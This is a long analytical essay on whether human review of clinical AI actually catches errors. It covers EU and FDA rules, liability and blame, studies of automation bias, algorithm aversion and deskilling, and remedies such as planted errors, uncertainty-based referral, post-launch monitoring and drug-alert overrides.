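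*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* supports a different remedy, letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases. If the warfarin software could safely handle 90 stable patients, the pharmacist would have two minutes for each of the other 30. But the patient on clarithromycin also looked stable, so the clinic would first have to show that the software can pick out the safe cases.

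### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European law makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build these measures into the software or specify steps for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses it.

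As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

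Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access, and the ability to override or stop it is causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but people can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A warfarin clinic could train its pharmacist and give her an override and a stop button, but leave her only thirty seconds for each case. A regulator might argue that she lacked the necessary support, but the Act doesn't say how much support is enough.

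If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for drug doses, although many hospitals already require two people to check chemotherapy.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and AI in healthcare can qualify as high-risk in two main ways. First, a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so it should include the warfarin software. Second, a system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, such as triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, or assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance.

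Much of the AI used to develop and monitor medicines falls outside both routes. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, which covers a lot of early drug discovery. Software that sorts side-effect reports for a drug company isn't normally a medical device and isn't on the list. People are still accountable for that work, but under medicines law rather than Article 14.

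The duties have not yet taken effect. An EU amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Prescribing software that counts as a device therefore has an extra year to comply, but it still needs the usual safety assessment under device law in the meantime.

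The General Data Protection Regulation also protects European patients. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a score might not escape the rule just because a doctor signs the form. But a court could treat a medical consultation differently from a loan application.

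### The FDA's fourth criterion

Decision-support software must meet four criteria to be exempt from US device rules. The fourth is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails this test is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence about it before it goes on sale and do some of the checking that the doctor can't.

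The guidance that the FDA reissued on 29 January 2026 sets out the information the reviewer should have. The software or its labelling should state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including whether their data represent the doctor's own patients. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected. The FDA wants companies to provide this background information even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. These are all recommendations, and a company may meet the criterion in another way.

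In the warfarin clinic, the pharmacist might learn from the labelling that the developers tested the software on very few people over 85. The screen might also show a warning that the software has no information about prescriptions from other clinics. That warning would have given her a reason to ask the patient about antibiotics.

Urgency leaves less time for review and, according to the FDA, makes automation bias worse. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them (an error of omission). The FDA therefore doesn't intend to enforce device rules on certain software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or a spine surgeon, but it still oversees such software for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

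This approach accounts for the urgency of the medical task but not for the time a clinician actually has. Adjusting a stable patient's warfarin is rarely urgent, but the pharmacist has only thirty seconds because of staffing, which the developer doesn't control. A clinic could therefore buy exempt software whose basis takes ten minutes to review without giving staff that time, and neither the FDA nor the pharmacist would have checked the recommendation properly.

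The agency could reasonably reply that it regulates products, not hospital staff schedules. It also says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. Those tests would be more informative if participants had as little time as they have at work.

### Liability and the nearest human

If a patient on warfarin bleeds after a wrong dose, the patient's lawyer can quickly identify the pharmacist who signed for it. To win a negligence claim in the United States, a patient generally has to show that a clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. The patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the manufacturer.

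Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that this standard encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows unusual advice from the software risks liability if it goes wrong, even if the software is right more often than usual practice.

Ordinary people seem to judge doctors in a partly similar way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in hypothetical cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more reasonable than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage. An online survey is weak evidence of what a real jury would do, but the results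 suggest that doctors could have legal as well as practical reasons to accept software's advice.

In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame can fall on people who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

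One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. Official accounts still gave the operators much of the blame. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted badly, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

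The warfarin pharmacist is in a similar position. Investigators will find that she approved the dose, but they may never ask who gave her only thirty seconds to check it or why the other doctor's prescription wasn't on her screen. Elish's argument still allows for operators to be at fault. A pharmacist who had ten minutes and a clear warning about clarithromycin but approved the dose without looking would deserve much of the blame.

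People may check less carefully if they expect somebody else to take the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that employers should also worry about staff who have no real choice. In this experiment on human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If clinicians react similarly, requiring them to sign off on a decision they can't really change won't make them feel responsible for it. But the experiment measured how overseers saw their own part in a crash, so it doesn't show how courts would treat them.

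### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let the people who chose the software avoid responsibility for it, since an agency can answer complaints by pointing to the person who has the final say.

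Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. A health service that wanted a person to approve every automated warfarin dose would first have to test whether people in that role catch bad doses.

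A defender of oversight could reply that many of the failures come from poor working conditions, which employers can change. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions help identify specific repairs, such as a better screen or fewer patients per clinician. Green can accept this and still ask for proof that the repairs work.

The legal scholar Johann Laux gives another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024). He agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions that don't simply trust them, for example by making them justify their decisions. He also separates oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards, since the two need different safeguards. His approach seems better than insisting that people are reliable, and it is fairly close to Green's own proposal.

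Others draw a more radical conclusion from the same weakness. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argues that AI alone is likely to be better at cognitive medical tasks than doctors, with or without AI. Its authors include ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, the head of the company Curai Health and the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. They expect the gap to widen as software improves and doctors lose skills. This is a forecast, and some of them have a commercial interest in it. If it came true, it would weaken the case for a human in the loop, but a human in command would still have to decide which tasks the software performs and when to stop it.

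### The American Medical Association's 2026 policies

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, wants doctors to stay in charge without bearing all the liability. In March 2026, it reported that 81% of doctors in its survey used AI professionally (AMA, 2026). Respondents ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory steps that would help them trust and adopt AI.

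In June the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, opposed using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a doctor's review when insurers decide what to cover, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. It also called for standards of evidence for decision support and regular audits of clinical review tools. An audit might follow a significant change to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

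The AMA then published a framework in October for agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Under the framework, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, software should be given clinical authority on the basis of evidence, and accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that principle, most of the responsibility for the thirty-second check would fall on the clinic that designed it, and on the vendor if the vendor knew that missing prescriptions made the doses unsafe. The framework isn't binding, so a court could decide differently.

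A second framework, published later that month, covers liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it splits responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such a clause can make a hospital or doctor cover the vendor's legal costs, so the hospital may have to pay even if a court blames the developer for a faulty dose.

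On 9 November the House of Delegates adopted two further positions, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will seek laws that protect doctors from liability when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. It also holds that if a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the doctor.

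Protecting doctors who decline advice would address the problem in the mock-juror study, where jurors judged doctors more harshly for rejecting a recommendation for standard care. It would also make the override that Article 14 requires more useful, because doctors would be less afraid to use it. But broad protection would also cover a doctor who prescribed daily methotrexate and dismissed a correct warning that the dose should be weekly. A better law would protect only doctors who can give a clinical reason for the override.

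Shifting liability for defective products to vendors also doesn't cover cases where the product works as described but the hospital uses it badly. The AMA's October frameworks give health systems some of the responsibility, and some lawmakers agree. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that California will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI performs in patient care. A hospital that may be liable for a wrong dose has more reason to examine whether thirty seconds is enough time to check a dose.

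## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The fourth premise of the argument for human interpretation is that human reviewers supply what an AI prediction lacks. Testing this premise requires counting both the wrong outputs that reviewers accept and the correct outputs that they replace with wrong ones. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, which leads them to accept wrong outputs, but the article doesn't mention wrongful overrides. When software is fairly accurate, wrongful overrides can do more damage than the review prevents.

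### How review can add errors

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, such as suggested diagnoses, and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs. They fix 120 of the 200 errors but spoil 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs, which leaves 178 wrong outputs.

If the hospital then buys a better system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same reviewers make things worse:

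| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Fixed | Missed | Newly introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | about 100 | about 120 |

In general, let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers correct, and $w$ the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

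which is lower than $e$ only if

$$e > \frac{w}{w + c}$$

The reviewers in the example break even at an AI error rate of 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. Below that rate, they would have to become more reluctant to change outputs in order to help. At an error rate of 0.5%, they help only if they spoil fewer than about 0.3% of the correct outputs.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't. With the better system, reviewers introduce about 3.3 errors for each one they fix, so review still reduces harm overall if the errors they fix are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones they introduce. That is quite possible if reviewers mostly catch missed heart attacks and mostly introduce unnecessary blood tests. Review also takes time. At thirty seconds each, 10,000 checks take 83 hours and, with the first system, remove 22 errors.

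### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can be a sensible way to save effort. If software is right 98% of the time, a doctor who always agrees with it will also be right 98% of the time, with less work. But her review will catch none of the software's errors, so it won't make patients any safer.

Researchers measure automation bias by making some of the advice wrong on purpose. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the images looked, after showing them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 20% of the time, and very experienced ones 46%.

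Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong grade for more than half of the wrong suggestions and for 18% of the correct ones. At those rates, their review would improve on the suggested grades only if more than 28% of the suggestions were wrong. That figure doesn't carry over to real clinics, because a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones, and a difference of one grade does not always change what happens to the patient. It does show that experts can fall well short of the invented reviewers above.

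Explanations of how the software reached an answer may help doctors check it. In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this with 457 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. In some cases, the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured heart failure whenever a patient had a high body mass index.

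AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When an explanation accompanied the biased prediction, accuracy still fell by about nine points. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so clinicians could in principle have noticed that those parts had little to do with the diagnosis, but few seem to have done so. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by over four points, so the clinicians were following both models and were not very good at telling which one to trust.

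### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, whereas the example above assumed a constant 60%. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

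Trained radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test mammograms to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, where few patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test mammograms, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session in which half the patients had cancer.

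After a long run of normal images, people tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting anything. A pharmacist who has approved 300 correct doses in a row may well do the same when checking the next one. More accurate software makes this worse because the reviewer sees fewer errors.

The same caution also reduces false alarms, so it doesn't necessarily increase the total number of errors. Suppose that, with the better system, reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 60%, but wrongly change only 0.2% of correct outputs. They fix 20 of the 50 errors and introduce about 20 new ones, so the hospital pays for 10,000 checks and still has about 50 errors.

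### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from software that is more accurate than they are. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI model had a higher C-statistic than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard Medical School ran the study, attributes this to *automation neglect*, which means giving the software's output too little weight.

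Goh and colleagues found something similar with a language model in a 2024 trial. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to the model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors with ordinary resources, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. A model that scored this well alone should have helped the doctors by more than two points, though some may have asked it poor questions.

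An article from epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with high expertise. It argues that supervision by doctors may therefore lower accuracy in some cases. Experts' scepticism is harmful when the software is right but useful when it is wrong. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were also the best at resisting wrong advice.

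A large trial in Kenya shows how clinicians respond to AI advice during ordinary work, although the AI was checking the clinicians rather than the reverse. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of those in the trial had AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It read what the officer typed into the patient's record and automatically gave advice on diagnosis and treatment. If the model classed something in the record as wrong or harmful, the tool showed a red alert, which the officer could ignore.

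An expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of the officers' decisions were justified.

Even if the 716 unjustified decisions included all 82 cases with neutral or unsafe advice and all 195 cases in which the officer complied fully, 439 would remain. So in the panel's view, officers departed from sound advice without good reason in at least 44% of the alerts. But the officers had met the patients, and some may have had reasons they didn't write down.

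The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate favoured the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included the possibility of no effect. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

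Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate in records from officers who had the tool. An earlier and larger study in the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to the tool. But the improvement in the records did not produce a measurable gain in patients' health. Ignored alerts may be part of the reason. The clinics also had regular audits already, and few of their patients got worse with or without the software, which left little room for improvement.

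### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch errors only if they could have done the work themselves. Doctors who let software do the work may gradually lose that ability, so a review process that works at first may stop working within a few years.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths and some in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it.

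If the software caused this fall, it reduced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study was not randomised, so the fall may have other causes. Doctors may have used AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the rest, or they may have been busier in the later period. The result justifies a longer, randomised study but is weak evidence of what will happen in other specialties.

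There is little other evidence on whether clinicians lose skill when they use AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers rarely discussed loss of skill and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it. They also found studies in which training on AI tools improved diagnosis, particularly among novices, so exposure to these tools doesn't have to make clinicians worse. A hospital could have its doctors do some cases unaided each month, which would protect their skills and show whether those skills were fading.

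### What the pooled studies show

Most studies report that clinicians do better with AI than without it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found positive results in 121, but a positive result could mean that clinicians worked faster or liked the tool. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias.

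A positive result also does not show whether the clinicians improved on the software. Of the review's 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 reported how well the AI did alone. The results of the other 31 cannot show whether clinicians corrected the software's errors or did worse than it would have done alone.

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies. It reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working separately. Strong and colleagues, who date the analysis to 2025, add that the effects varied with the clinicians' expertise and how they worked with the software.

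Experiments outside medicine show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI in all fields. They express results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

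AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better performer uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Still, the same team found similar results in 2024 in a conventional analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better performer.

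The 2024 analysis also suggests that adding a person helps when people are better than the AI at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 in those cases, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is to be expected, because better software leaves a reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly change.

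Language models improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a fairly small amount on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an effect size of $g$ = 0.20 across 15 studies with 498 physicians. Another meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the quality of clinical documents improved but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. A reviewer may correct the style of a fluent summary and still leave a false statement in it.

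Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* describes a study at one hospital in which doctors edited AI drafts explaining end-of-life care in intensive care. Thirty health professionals rated the texts for medical validity. An estimated 85% of ratings for the edited drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for texts by doctors alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. The team may have done better because the doctors could improve a whole draft rather than having to accept or reject a single answer. The type of task may also have helped, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI perform about equally well on creative tasks, whereas AI tends to be clearly better on decisions.

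### When AI works alone

If AI is better than doctors at diagnosis, a hospital could reasonably ask why it should involve doctors at all. Two studies from 2026 give hospitals more reason to ask this.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in Nature, describes MIRA, a system that can manage an emergency patient's care from first questions to treatment inside a simulated hospital record. It can order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange admissions, with more than 85,000 options. The researchers tested it on over 500 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real American hospital records, and compared it with two groups of doctors, one of four board-certified physicians and the other of two board-certified physicians and four residents. Gupta reports that on 311 cases, MIRA's diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time and the doctors' 78.1%.

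The other study compared OpenAI's o1 series of models with doctors on six reasoning tasks, including assessing new emergency patients and planning their care. The models did better across the tasks, according to TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*. Thomas Buckley, one of the lead researchers, called their performance "pretty astronomical" and said it was time to fund clinical trials. He also said AI was still very far from reproducing all of a doctor's reasoning, since doctors examine patients and look at scans.

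MIRA was also tested without real patients, exchanging text messages with a second AI program that played the patient. According to Nature Asia, that program's answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. To write those notes, a doctor had already asked the patient useful questions and recorded the answers that seemed to matter. A real patient may forget a symptom, mention the important one last or lie about drinking. MIRA also could not see whether someone looked grey or winced when they sat up. The doctors in the comparison lost these clues too, so the test removed much of what they normally add to a diagnosis.

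Stanford Medicine (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. MIRA's test was better than most in this respect because its cases came from real records. Researchers still need to measure whether doctors outperform AI in real consultations, and by how much. Any lead doctors have may also shrink because, according to The Decoder, MIRA ran on a base model that was already outdated when the results appeared.

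Doctors who are less accurate than the software can still be useful reviewers if they make different mistakes. If an AI system is right 87.8% of the time, then by the formula above, doctors who corrected 60% of its errors would improve the result as long as they changed fewer than about 8% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A doctor who can examine the patient might manage that. A doctor who only rereads the record the software used probably won't, because, as with Meehl's formulas, the doctor has no new information to add.

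### Changing how people review

The simplest remedy for automation bias is the sequential workflow, in which clinicians reach their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This makes disagreements harder to overlook. It also gives the hospital a record it could not otherwise get of clinicians' answers before and after seeing the output, so researchers can count how often the advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often it did the reverse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven sets of clinical results collected this way, including three from an endoscopy study with 274 medical professionals.

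In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who drafted a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinics treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which one had AI help. This is a stronger test than one based on written cases, because the doctors had examined the patients themselves.

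Judging a case before seeing the software's answer takes extra time and may encourage people to defend their first answer. It could lead clinicians who already give software too little weight, as the 227 radiologists did, to neglect it even more. The approach is therefore better suited to hospitals that have found their staff agree with the software too readily.

A hospital can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors by planting some. Airport security services already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could similarly insert a wrong diagnosis into one in every few hundred AI outputs. It would need roughly 90 errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points. Planting these errors takes much less work than finding natural ones. If the AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time,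 experts would have to recheck about 18,000 outputs to find 90 errors.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, because errors become less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe's group reduced misses by adding short sessions in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. But if planted errors are frequent enough to change behaviour, the measured catch rate will overstate how many errors reviewers catch once the planting stops. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches an absurd dose may still miss a plausible wrong diagnosis. The software must withdraw every planted error before it can affect a patient, including those the reviewer approves.

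Planted errors can show whether reviewers accept wrong outputs, but not whether they reject correct ones. A hospital that tests reviewers this way should also include correct outputs that look odd, because a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would do very well on a test that contained only errors.

### Showing uncertainty and referring doubtful cases

Software could also show how uncertain it is, so that reviewers know where to look. The evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, researchers reported better understanding or accuracy, but in 22 they found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. Some studies are in both groups. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, though they caution that their comparison doesn't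 establish cause.

In the chest X-ray study, uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. AI helped most when its confidence was high and the radiologist was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and doctors read the rest, with doctors seeing AI predictions only when they are unsure themselves.

This kind of referral could leave fewer errors than reviewing every output. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 150 of the 200 errors. If reviewers check only those 1,000 and still catch 60% of the errors in them, they fix 90. If they spoil 1% of the 850 correct outputs, they introduce about 9. The total falls from 200 to about 119, compared with 178 when they reviewed everything. Reviewers would do a tenth of the work, or could spend ten times as long on each case. The low-prevalence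 effect should also be weaker, because 15% of the doubtful outputs are wrong.

The benefit of referring doubtful cases to reviewers depends on whether the software's errors are concentrated in those cases. If the doubtful cases contain no more errors than a random sample would, about 20, reviewers will fix 12 and introduce about 10, reducing the total only from 200 to about 198. Jabbour's biased models illustrate the danger, since a model that favours heart failure in every heavy patient may be most confident where it is wrong. Stanford Medicine notes that very few of the 500 studies measured whether models could identify when their outputs were uncertain. Before a hospital relies on referral, it needs to know what share of its software's errors are in the doubtful cases. It should also have people check a random sample of the confident outputs, because otherwise nobody will see the errors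 there.

Referral also changes the kind of oversight. For the 9,000 high-confidence outputs, people at most monitor the system without reviewing each output, and someone must be accountable for the decision to let those outputs through. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results than other arrangements, but a hospital should divide a task this way only if it has measured the errors that both its staff and the AI make on that task.

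### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch can't show how well human review will work a year later, because vendors update the software, patients change, and staff get used to the alerts. Similarly, outreach workers in Rhode Island gradually stopped looking at the neighbourhoods their map marked as priorities.

Few hospitals seem to have a system for tracking whether human reviewers catch AI errors. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Some may have had one and not reported it. Strong and colleagues found that only six of their 140 studies even proposed continuous monitoring as a safeguard.

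The override rate, which many hospitals' software may already record, is close to useless on its own for judging whether reviewers catch AI errors. A rate of 5% could mean that reviewers are catching most errors or that they are overriding good outputs. The Kenyan panel used a better method, judging both the AI's advice and the clinician's response to it. A hospital could do the same each month with a random sample that includes outputs the reviewers accepted, since any missed errors would be among them.

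It should repeat the exercise whenever the software changes, even if the change is an improvement. In the example at the start of this section, a new version that cut the AI's error rate from 2% to 0.5% would make a slightly helpful review harmful, and the reviewers could not tell this from the cases they see.

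## Prescribing and dispensing

Prescribing software has warned doctors about dangerous doses and drug combinations for decades, mostly by applying written rules, so researchers have had time to review thousands of overridden warnings and judge whether doctors were right to override them. Much less evidence of this kind exists for newer tools, such as the AI system that began processing prescription renewals in Utah in 2026.

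### Interaction and dose alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early studies and found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Many of these overrides are correct. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts in American clinics. Doctors overrode about half of them, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

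An allergy alert may appear because someone once recorded an upset stomach from codeine as an allergy, even though the patient has taken codeine safely since. A kidney alert warns that the patient clears a drug slowly, so a normal dose may build up to a toxic level. If doctors override both at similar rates, a hospital that tracked only those rates would treat the alerts as equally unhelpful. It should probably remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney ones.

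When clinicians override medication alerts, a small share of inappropriate overrides can cause much of the harm. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 2.7 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. At those rates, about 74 such events followed the roughly 450 inappropriate overrides, and about 55 followed the 2,000 appropriate ones.

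False alarms weaken review because doctors learn from them that reading an alert is usually a waste of time. Suppose a doctor sees 60 alerts in a shift and three of them matter. At 20 seconds each, reading them all properly takes 20 minutes, 19 of them spent on alerts that change nothing. If she starts closing alerts unread, she saves that time but misses the three that matter. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same patient encounter.

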